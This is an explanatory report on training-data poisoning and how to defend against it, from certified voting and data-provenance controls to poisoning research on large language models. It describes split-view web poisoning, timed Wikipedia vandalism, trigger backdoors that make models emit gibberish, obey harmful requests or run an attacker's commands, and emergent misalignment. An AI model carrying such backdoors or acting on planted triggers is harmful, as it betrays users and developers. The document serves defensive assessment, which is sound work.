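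Data that form a network are harder to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) tested partition voting on Cora-ML, a set of research papers linked by citations. Simply dividing the labels among 100 models reduced accuracy to just over 20%. Dividing the citations instead, into more than about 30 groups, gave worse results than a model that ignored citations. The paper's own method generally restored accuracy to 70–80% and certified more predictions. But if the attacker could change both labels and citations, only about ten groups were practical, and hardly any predictions had a usable certificate against even one change.

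A vote among models may protect far better in practice than its certificate guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes its certificates for text as conservative and also tests a real attack. The attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data, the examples that teach a language model which answers people prefer, to make the model bring up a chosen subject. For one subject, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against a vote of 20 models. This is good evidence that voting protects against this attack, but not that it would protect against one designed to defeat the vote.

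### Matching the method to the threat

A tolerant method is worth its drawbacks only if it can withstand as many bad records as the adversary can add, so a defender should work out that number before comparing accuracy. Partition voting fails this test for the hospital. A certificate for 200 added records would take at least 401 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 25 records. Only 50 patients have the rare disease, so at least 351 of the models would never see a case. The vote would give these patients the common diagnosis by a wide margin, and the wrong diagnosis would be certified.

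With fixed arrows, simple counting guarantees the diagnosis for the distinctive pattern against 29 false records, whereas a vote of ten models could never guarantee it against more than five. Voting makes more sense when the model is too complex to analyse and there are plenty of records for every group of patients that matters.

Voting on a graph's links has the same trade-off. Suppose the hospital divides its 10,000 records into ten groups and keeps a link only if at least six groups show it. The attacker then needs about nine false records in each of six groups, or 54 in all, to link sex to the rare disease, compared with 22 without voting. But in a typical group of 1,000 patients, $\chi^2$ for a visit to Asia and tuberculosis would be about 1.5 instead of 15.4, so the vote would remove that true link.

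If the hospital confirmed every recorded finding and the outsider could change only diagnoses, the methods for label attacks would suit it better. Where the errors are extreme measurements, medians and ranks take little computation and need no outside knowledge. A strong prior suits a rare condition that medicine already understands, but it would be a poor choice for a new disease. The hospital should test its preferred method against the ordinary one on trusted cases, after training each on clean data and under the worst attack its tests can find. Suppose a robust method adds one percentage point to the error when the training data is clean and cuts the error by 14 points under attack. It then lowers the average error if more than about one training run in 15 is poisoned. If the hospital must keep the error below a fixed limit even under attack, it may need the robust method even if attacks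 are rarer than that.

The hospital has a better option because all the outsider's records arrive through one clinic's account, a fact that Levine and Feizi's hash does not use. If the hospital assigns uploads to groups by account instead of by content, his 200 records all reach the same model and can change only one vote. Five models would then be enough. Each would learn from about 2,000 of the hospital's own records. Among the patients with the distinctive pattern, about nine would have the rare disease and three the common condition. Most or all of the five models should give the right diagnosis, and a majority of at least four to one survives the loss of a vote. The protection depends on the account names being genuine. An outsider who could also upload under two other clinics' names might reach three of the five models and decide the diagnosis.

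## Protecting training data from source to training run

No learning algorithm can verify from the records alone that an account name is genuine. The hospital therefore needs controls at every step from the data's source to the model, and evidence that those controls worked.

### One record's route

Suppose a breathless patient visits a hospital's partner clinic. A nurse enters her findings, a doctor enters a diagnosis, and the clinic uploads the record. The hospital stores it, a script merges it with other clinics' records, and a training job reads the merged file.

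| Stage | Who could make the record wrong | Control | Evidence the control leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The patient, the nurse, or anyone with the clinic's password | Personal logins and signed uploads | A signature and a time for each upload |
| Labelling | The doctor who enters the diagnosis | A second doctor who diagnoses independently | Both diagnoses, and how often such pairs differ |
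| Storage | Database administrators and intruders | Limited write access, with hashes kept elsewhere | An access log, and hashes that anyone can recompute |
| Transformation | Whoever writes or edits the script | Review by someone else, and a frozen copy of the script | Hashes of the input, the script and the output |
| Training | Whoever launches the job | A job that refuses any file except the approved one | A log that links the model to the file's hash |

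Transformation is easy to overlook because the people involved usually mean well. In the earlier example, nurses skipped the smoking question for some patients. If an approved script had dropped those incomplete records, smoking would have appeared to protect the lungs, yet every hash would still match. The script should therefore also log what it discards. The log would show that the script had dropped 25% of the patients who could breathe normally and none of the others, which should make a reviewer suspicious.

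### What each control proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code. Simpler checksums catch accidental damage, but an attacker can often alter a file without changing its checksum. A matching cryptographic hash shows that a file is the same one somebody hashed earlier, but not that its contents were true or that the first copy was sound. If the hospital hashes each upload on arrival, the outsider's 31 false records get valid hashes too.

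The hospital should keep its hashes where the people who can write to the database can't reach them, because an intruder who replaces both a file and its hash leaves a matching pair. A single hash for the whole file shows that something changed but not where. Using a separate hash for each record makes it possible to locate an altered record but not to detect a deleted one, since the remaining records still match. Hashing the list of record hashes as well solves both problems, and the list takes up only about 320 kilobytes for 10,000 records.

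A digital signature also helps identify the sender. The clinic signs its upload with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these contents. If the clinic's computer signs every upload automatically, an outsider who has taken over the account gets valid signatures too. Keeping the key on a card that a doctor has to insert would make this harder. Signatures also don't prevent someone from sending the same batch twice, which would make weak associations look stronger, so each batch needs a serial number inside the signed contents.

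Access control limits who can write to the database, and the access log shows which accounts did. A complete log can show that one clinic's account never touched another clinic's records, but not that authorised users entered accurate data. An administrator who can edit the log can hide his own changes, so the log should go to a system he doesn't run.

The hospital can version its dataset by keeping every approved state of the data unchanged under its own identifier and recording in each model's training log which version it used. Anyone can then list the differences between two versions. After the attack on the rare disease, the list would include 31 new patients from one clinic with a pattern of findings that only 60 of the previous 10,000 patients had. The comparison gives a reviewer specific records to check, but it does not certify either version as sound.

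Provenance records are only as reliable as the people and programs that wrote them. They are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a hospital learns in June that someone has had a clinic's password since March, good provenance lets it identify which records to remove and which models to retrain. Without it, the hospital would have to guess or discard much more data.

### Consistent records and true ones

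Most of these controls detect changes made outside the approved process, but businesses have long had to worry about false entries made inside it. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) observed that most discussions of computer security concerned disclosure, whereas a business that manages assets cares mainly about data integrity. They proposed a policy based on commercial practice. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October in response to their paper, sums up the policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

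In a well-formed transaction, a user can change data only through an approved procedure that keeps it consistent. A bookkeeper, for example, has to change a balance by posting an entry that debits one account and credits another, rather than overwriting it. Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. The employee who orders goods isn't the one who confirms their delivery or pays for them. A company needs both rules because its accounts can balance even after it pays for goods that never arrived, so someone at the loading dock has to check the records against what was delivered.

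The hospital could make every upload a well-formed transaction by using a form that rejects impossible ages, unknown diagnosis codes and uploads above the quota. The outsider's 31 records would still pass, because they describe plausible patients. Separation of duties would be much harder for him to get around. If the hospital's own doctors had to confirm each diagnosis, he would have to find real patients instead of inventing them.

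This protection disappears if the second doctor signs without checking the record. An assessor can measure how often that happens by adding records with known errors to the queue, counting how many the doctor catches, and removing all the planted records before training. The same rule applies to later steps, so the author of a transformation script shouldn't approve it, and nobody who supplies training records should be able to alter the test cases.

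### Web datasets that changed after curation

Some of the largest image datasets lacked a basic check that users received the data the curators had seen. Their maintainers published lists of image web addresses, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright kept them from distributing the images, so users downloaded the images themselves, sometimes years later. The images could change even though the list stayed the same, because whoever owned a domain controlled what its addresses returned.

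Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such datasets. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve new images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards, which the researchers call split-view poisoning. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, counted it as expired if all four lookups failed, and checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. The table gives some of their results, with lower bounds in the last column.

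| Dataset | Released | Data on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |

For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets were vulnerable too. Collecting COYO-700M had taken nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

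Altering a very small share of a dataset is enough for a targeted attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the dataset. They left the captions alone because someone who buys a domain can't change them. A model trained on this copy misclassified the chosen image as intended in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a particular image as unsuitable succeeded more than 90% of the time.

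The researchers also bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They returned only error messages, but could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They then looked for real attacks by searching CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found no evidence of an attack.

The proposed remedy is for the curator to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image and for the user's software to discard any image that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning of any image that was sound when the curator hashed it. But websites often resize, crop or re-encode images for innocent reasons, which also changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, apparently without stopping any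 attack. The 1.1 million left may also be unrepresentative, since websites that leave their images unchanged probably differ from those that don't.

A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same after small edits, would keep more of the images. COYO-700M came with such hashes, but they offer little security because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same hash as the original.

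In a later revision of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that several maintainers responded by adding SHA-256 hashes of the image contents to CC3M, CC12M and four LAION datasets. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, but users still have to run the check. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

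Hashes don't protect against bad content added before the curator computes them. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles, which many developers use as training data. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could vandalise an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would preserve the edit even if a volunteer reversed it minutes later. Everyone who downloaded the snapshot would get the vandalised article in a file whose hash matched. The researchers made no edits, but they estimated from past records that such an attack could reach 6.5% of articles, ignoring obstacles such as bans.

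Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged that Wikipedia snapshots are vulnerable to malicious edits. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Researchers estimate that editors reverse about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also make it much harder for an attacker to predict when a given article will be copied. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks valid to human readers.

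### The 2025 guidance from security agencies

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published non-binding joint guidance on these problems. The guidance, *AI Data Security*, sets out ten practices, including encryption, access control and secure deletion.

The agencies recommend that organisations digitally sign the original data and that anyone who later revises it signs the revision, using a method that should resist future quantum computers. Organisations should record changes in a signed, append-only ledger. Before each training run, they should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the whole database. For datasets made of web addresses, the agencies adopt the hash remedy and add that curators should periodically download the data again to look for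 changes.

Raw web crawls have no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use crawled data until better safeguards exist.

An assessor can test much of this directly. Recomputing hashes and signatures is quick, so there is no reason to check only a sample. The assessor can also alter one record in a copy of the database, start a training run and see whether it aborts. Suppliers' promises are harder to evaluate. The agencies want suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material, but a supplier who never looked could honestly sign that. The supplier's filtering methods, and test results showing how well they work, would be better evidence.

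Assessors shouldn't treat gradual change in a model's performance as reassuring. The agencies suggest that slow changes probably reflect natural drift and that abrupt ones are more likely to come from an attack, but this advice could mislead. Gradual attacks worked against both the Abilene traffic detector and the Chest Clinic network. Abrupt changes can also be innocent, such as a switch from miles to kilometres, which the agencies themselves give as an example of drift.

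Even with perfect compliance, the hospital's 31 false records would remain if they came through a valid account with a valid signature. To find them, the assessor has to compare records with patients' charts at the clinic. A random sample of 300 from the 10,031 records would miss all 31 about 39% of the time. But only 46 records have both the distinctive pattern and the common diagnosis, and checking those 46 charts would expose every false record.

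### The data-quality duty in EU law

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act concerns the quality of data more than its custody. In the version adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, to know where it came from, and to examine it for harmful biases and gaps. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

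These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them shortly before they were due to take effect for many systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- *2 December 2027* for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and education.
- *2 August 2028* for AI in products that already come under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

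The dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. Those standards matter to an assessor because, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a provider that follows them will have a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate, so without a standard, the assessor and the provider have to justify one from the system's purpose.

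For the hospital's network, an assessor could compare the ages, sexes and diagnoses in the training data with those of the patients it will serve. The assessor could also estimate the error rate by rechecking a random sample of records against charts and laboratory results, and sample small groups separately to see whether errors are concentrated there. The provider's written account of collection and labelling could be checked against the logs. These checks might expose problems that hashes can't, such as smokers who deny smoking, but they could still miss tampering as small as the outsider's.

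Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment allows providers and users of AI systems generally to process such data for this purpose if it is strictly necessary. Previously, this permission covered only providers of high-risk systems.

Providers of general-purpose AI models already have a narrower duty, in force since August 2025, to publish a summary of their training content. An assessor can check that the summary exists and compare it with what the provider says elsewhere, but can't use it to trace individual records.

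Legal 500 also describes a transitional rule under which a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. A private hospital that buys a diagnostic network in 2027 may therefore never have a legal right to expect compliance with Article 10. It should specify the evidence it needs in the contract, including the dataset's version, its hashes, the origin of its records and the measured error rate for each relevant patient group.

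## Judging data integrity for large language models

A buyer can't expect such complete evidence for a large language model, because nobody has read all the text used to train it. Developers build these models in two main stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text, or corpus, mostly from the public web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or operates software. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, point out that developers usually choose fine-tuning data privately, whereas anyone who publishes on the web can try to influence pretraining.

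A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore needs 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. Someone who checked one document a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need over 2,000 years to check them all. Spot checks don't help much either. If 250 of those documents were bad, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one.

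Developers rely on automatic filters, which remove most web text but don't look for poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that an outsider adds to a web page would end up in a training set. They worked on stored copies of pages, so they altered nothing online. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language, quality and format. Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia supplies in one modern corpus (0.067%). Pages with genuine comments passed the filters at a rate of 7.2%, which the researchers don't consider a significant difference, so the filters weren't singling out poisoned pages.

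### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that means writing 260 million tokens, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by pretraining 72 models from scratch.

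The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that testers can measure without fine-tuning.

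The researchers tested the backdoor by giving each model 300 openings of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text.

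In experiments that needed less compute, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. When the researchers tested similar phrases as a control, the model kept writing in English. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

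Souly and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. They didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. Their largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they planted only simple behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the result makes poisoning through the data supply more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

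### Why a percentage is the wrong limit

A limit on the percentage of bad training tokens can protect a small model but fail to protect a large one. Suppose a developer allows up to 0.001% of the training tokens to be bad. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the smallest model, with 12 billion training tokens, could contain about 71 of them, and the attack failed even with 100. The largest model could contain about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needed.

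The requirement should limit the number of documents instead. Write $R_{\text{trig}}$ for the expected loss on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger, and $m$ for the most documents he could get into the corpus. In the notation of the hospital example, the requirement is

$$R_{\text{trig}}(H(S \cup B)) \le b \quad \text{for every } B \text{ with at most } m \text{ documents}$$

A judgment of data integrity has to hold for any trigger, since the attacker picks it. The developer also has to estimate the number of poisoned documents, $m$, from the attacker's opportunities rather than from the size of the corpus. If 0.13% of attempted pages enter the corpus, which is Graf's rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in it would have to attempt about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider within reach of automated posting.

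The probability tables of a Bayesian network suggest why extra clean text doesn't dilute a trigger. False records do the most damage in a row that few real records match, and a phrase that never occurs in clean text is like a row with no real records. With a Beta(1,1) prior, 250 false positives in an empty row give an estimate of 251/252, or 99.6%, whether the rest of the file has a million records or a billion. This is only an analogy, because a language model isn't a table. Souly and colleagues mention that larger models learn from fewer examples, which is another likely factor.

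None of this changes the average error much, as with the hospital's rare disease. A trigger that appears in one input in a million can add at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate, even if the model fails every time.

Percentages still matter for the general quality of a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. It roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

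$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^a$$

They prove that if the training loss varies smoothly around a well-defined optimum, $a$ should generally be 2, so halving the contamination would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training length. One explanation they propose is that much of the useful information lies in rare, extreme examples. Whatever the exponent, this kind of damage depends on the share of training data that is contaminated. A developer who cares about overall quality can therefore reasonably set a percentage limit on contamination, but that limit doesn't protect against a rare trigger.

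### How many documents other attacks need

The figure of 250 poisoned examples applies to one simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters that tried to implant a hidden tool call in an agent, a model that acts through other software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but more were needed. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

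Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data with a more ambitious aim, to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They fully fine-tuned each model on clean data before testing it. Poisoning with 250 documents had no effect at any model size they tried. With 2,500, the best attack succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. These were single runs with irregular results (50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500 in the same model), so they don't establish a threshold, but they do show that Souly's number doesn't hold in general.

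For the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted, the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number. Planting 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as planting 4,000 among 10,000. This may be because a preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so clean examples can counteract it, whereas they can't counteract a rare trigger. That is a guess, since none of these experiments varied only the type of behaviour.

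| Experiment | Stage | Behaviour planted | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | Count: 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean fine-tuning | Running an attacker's command | Unclear: 250 failed, 2,500 barely worked |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | A hidden tool call | Count: under 750 failed, about 1,000 often worked |
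| Draganov and colleagues | Fine-tuning | A hidden preference | Share of the training set |

Hu and colleagues used much more poison to answer the question that Souly's team had left open. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned the models on clean data in three steps. One of their triggers was a kind of folder name that a user might mention in an ordinary request. In the model with 4 billion parameters, this trigger worked in 50.9% of single attempts, and it worked at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. A rare string of symbols worked much less often, at 1.8% and 10.5% on the same two measures. The clean fine-tuning barely weakened either backdoor.

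The usual tests did not detect the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size, and they never issued the command on a standard set of 300 prompts without the trigger.

The evidence is mixed on whether bigger models are more vulnerable to poisoned data. The folder-name backdoor worked on only 13.1% of prompts in the smallest of Hu's models, which suggests that vulnerability increases with size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different behaviour. They used poisoned text to make models favour one company over its rival, then fine-tuned them on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting what would happen in the leading commercial models, because the two teams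 planted different behaviours in mostly different sizes of model, and all their models were far smaller than the commercial ones.

### Medical misinformation

An attacker can spread a false belief without using a trigger. In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a simulated attack against the Pile, a public corpus that many developers have used. They planted false medical articles in it and trained models on the altered corpus.

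Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. A language model produced the 2,000 articles needed for US$5, and they increased harmful content in the trained model's output by 4.8%. The attack needed more documents than Souly's and had a much weaker effect, perhaps because the corpus already contained plenty of accurate text about vaccines. But anyone who asks about vaccines could receive the harmful answers, without using a secret phrase. A US government patient-safety summary, AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), concludes that even a small amount of medical misinformation can produce a model that endangers patients.

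According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones. A benchmark can miss poisoning that affects only one topic. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and a poisoned model gets three more of those ten wrong than a clean one would. Its score falls by 0.3 points, but the score of a model that usually gets 70% would vary by about 1.4 points from one such set of questions to another by chance alone. To find the damage, a tester would need a separate set of questions for every topic on which false advice could hurt someone.

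The team's proposed remedy checks the model's output instead of its training data. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, nearly in real time and on ordinary hardware. It works with any model and doesn't require access to the training data.

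At a sensitivity of 91.9%, the check misses 81 of every 1,000 harmful passages, and sensitivity doesn't measure how often it flags sound advice. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 passages are harmful and the check wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would catch 92 harmful passages and flag 495 sound ones, so about five out of six warnings would be false. A hospital should ask for both error rates, measured on the kind of questions its staff and patients ask. It should also ask what happens to claims that the graph doesn't cover, such as those about a new drug.

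### Narrow data with broad effects

A reviewer with medical knowledge could have spotted the false vaccine articles because they were about vaccines. But two findings from 2025 show that a record's subject can be a poor guide to what a model learns from it.

Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model behaves badly on a broad range of questions unrelated to the task. Reviewers therefore cannot rely on testing a model only on the subject of its fine-tuning data, because it could pass every such test and still give harmful answers on other subjects.

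In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why some questions bring out emergent misalignment more than others. They looked for a training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example. They also found that the original model's internal activity on a question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. The weak points therefore seem to lie partly in the original model. A developer should test a fine-tuned model on a wide range of unrelated questions and compare each result with the original model's, because an average could hide a few bad failures.

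### Traits passed on through unrelated data

The other finding is stranger. Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that has no visible connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then have it continue thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
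2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model sometimes names the animal its teacher model favors, even though a reviewer who read every training record would find only numbers. In one of Nief's experiments, a student trained on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

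The effect is real but fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The transfer was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves half the time had the same system prompt in training and testing. Without that prompt, the share fell to 12.9%.

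*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the central claim but finds that the strength of the effect depends on the trait, the task and the model. Ministral showed no effect, and Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a way to predict which traits will transfer. Its researchers induced each trait directly by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. Traits that were easy to induce this way also tended to transfer through data, while a love of raccoons or frogs was not easy to induce and did not transfer.

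Researchers disagree about whether the two models must be related. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same initial weights, because otherwise the same quirk in the numbers would not correspond to the same trait. It also notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, so doing either before training may be a simple precaution. *Beyond Owls* (2026) supports the view that relatedness matters, but it tested a skill instead of a preference. A version of the model Qwen that was good at counting letters wrote answers to general instructions. Training the ordinary Qwen on these answers raised its accuracy at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. The same procedure had almost no effect on Nemotron, a model from another developer, which scored 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron was able to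 learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for animals passed between small research models that had different initial weights, saw their data in a different order or learned from different corpora. The preferences even passed between models of different sizes, which can't share initial weights. These experiments could detect a small rise in the probability of one animal's name, so they may have picked up a weak transfer that a test of a new skill would miss. Taking training data from an unrelated model probably reduces the risk, but a developer shouldn't assume that the risk is gone.

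For anyone who fine-tunes a model on text from other models, knowing where the text came from is more useful than reading it. Records should identify which model wrote each example, what instructions it was given, and what tests of that model had shown. If one of the source models later turns out to have a bad trait, the developer can at least find the models trained on its output.

### Defences with test results

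Filters that look for unusual text have done badly at finding poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors on a fine-tuning set in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned. Each flagged the 2% of examples it ranked as most unusual, based on the instructions, the responses or both. Most combinations of detector and input found no poisoned examples. Rewriting the training text with another model may help against some attacks. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish triggers but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

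The certified voting schemes for smaller models are hard to apply to large language models, because a vote that could tolerate 250 added documents would need at least 501 separately pretrained models.

Detectors that monitor the finished model have better results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests one that tries to recognise inputs containing a trigger. On Llama 3.1 8B with a simple backdoor, its AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. On another model with a more complex trigger, two common detectors did little better than guessing, while the paper's detector remained nearly perfect.

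Even a detector that scores 0.99 can be hard to use when triggers are rare. If one input in a million has the trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The experiments used backdoors inserted during fine-tuning, and one inserted during pretraining might look different inside the model.

The maker of a backdoor detector can test it on a model with a known backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies one such model, Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. For most of the model's layers, a probe that identifies the current language from internal activity still detects English after the trigger, so a monitor looking for French in that activity would miss the attack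 until late in the computation.

Hu and colleagues think controlling what an agent can do is more practical. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run a command before it can cause this kind of harm, so a user can confine it to an isolated environment, restrict its permissions and require a person to approve risky actions. Hu and colleagues didn't test these measures, and the measures wouldn't stop a model from giving bad medical advice.

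An assessor who has to judge a particular language model could ask its developer for the following, or look for it in the system card, the document that describes a model and its tests:

- *Sources.* Which parts of the corpus could outsiders write to, and how many documents could one person have placed there?
- *A planted test.* What happened when the developer added a known number of harmless trigger documents to a smaller training run and put them through the same filters and fine-tuning? How many did it take to produce an effect?
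- *Text from other models.* Which models wrote any of the training data, and are they related to this one?
- *Results by topic.* How does the model perform on each subject where a false answer could do serious harm?

The planted test is the most informative of these because it measures the developer's actual defences against a stated number of documents. But it covers only the behaviour the developer chose to plant, and Hu's results show how much the number can depend on that choice.
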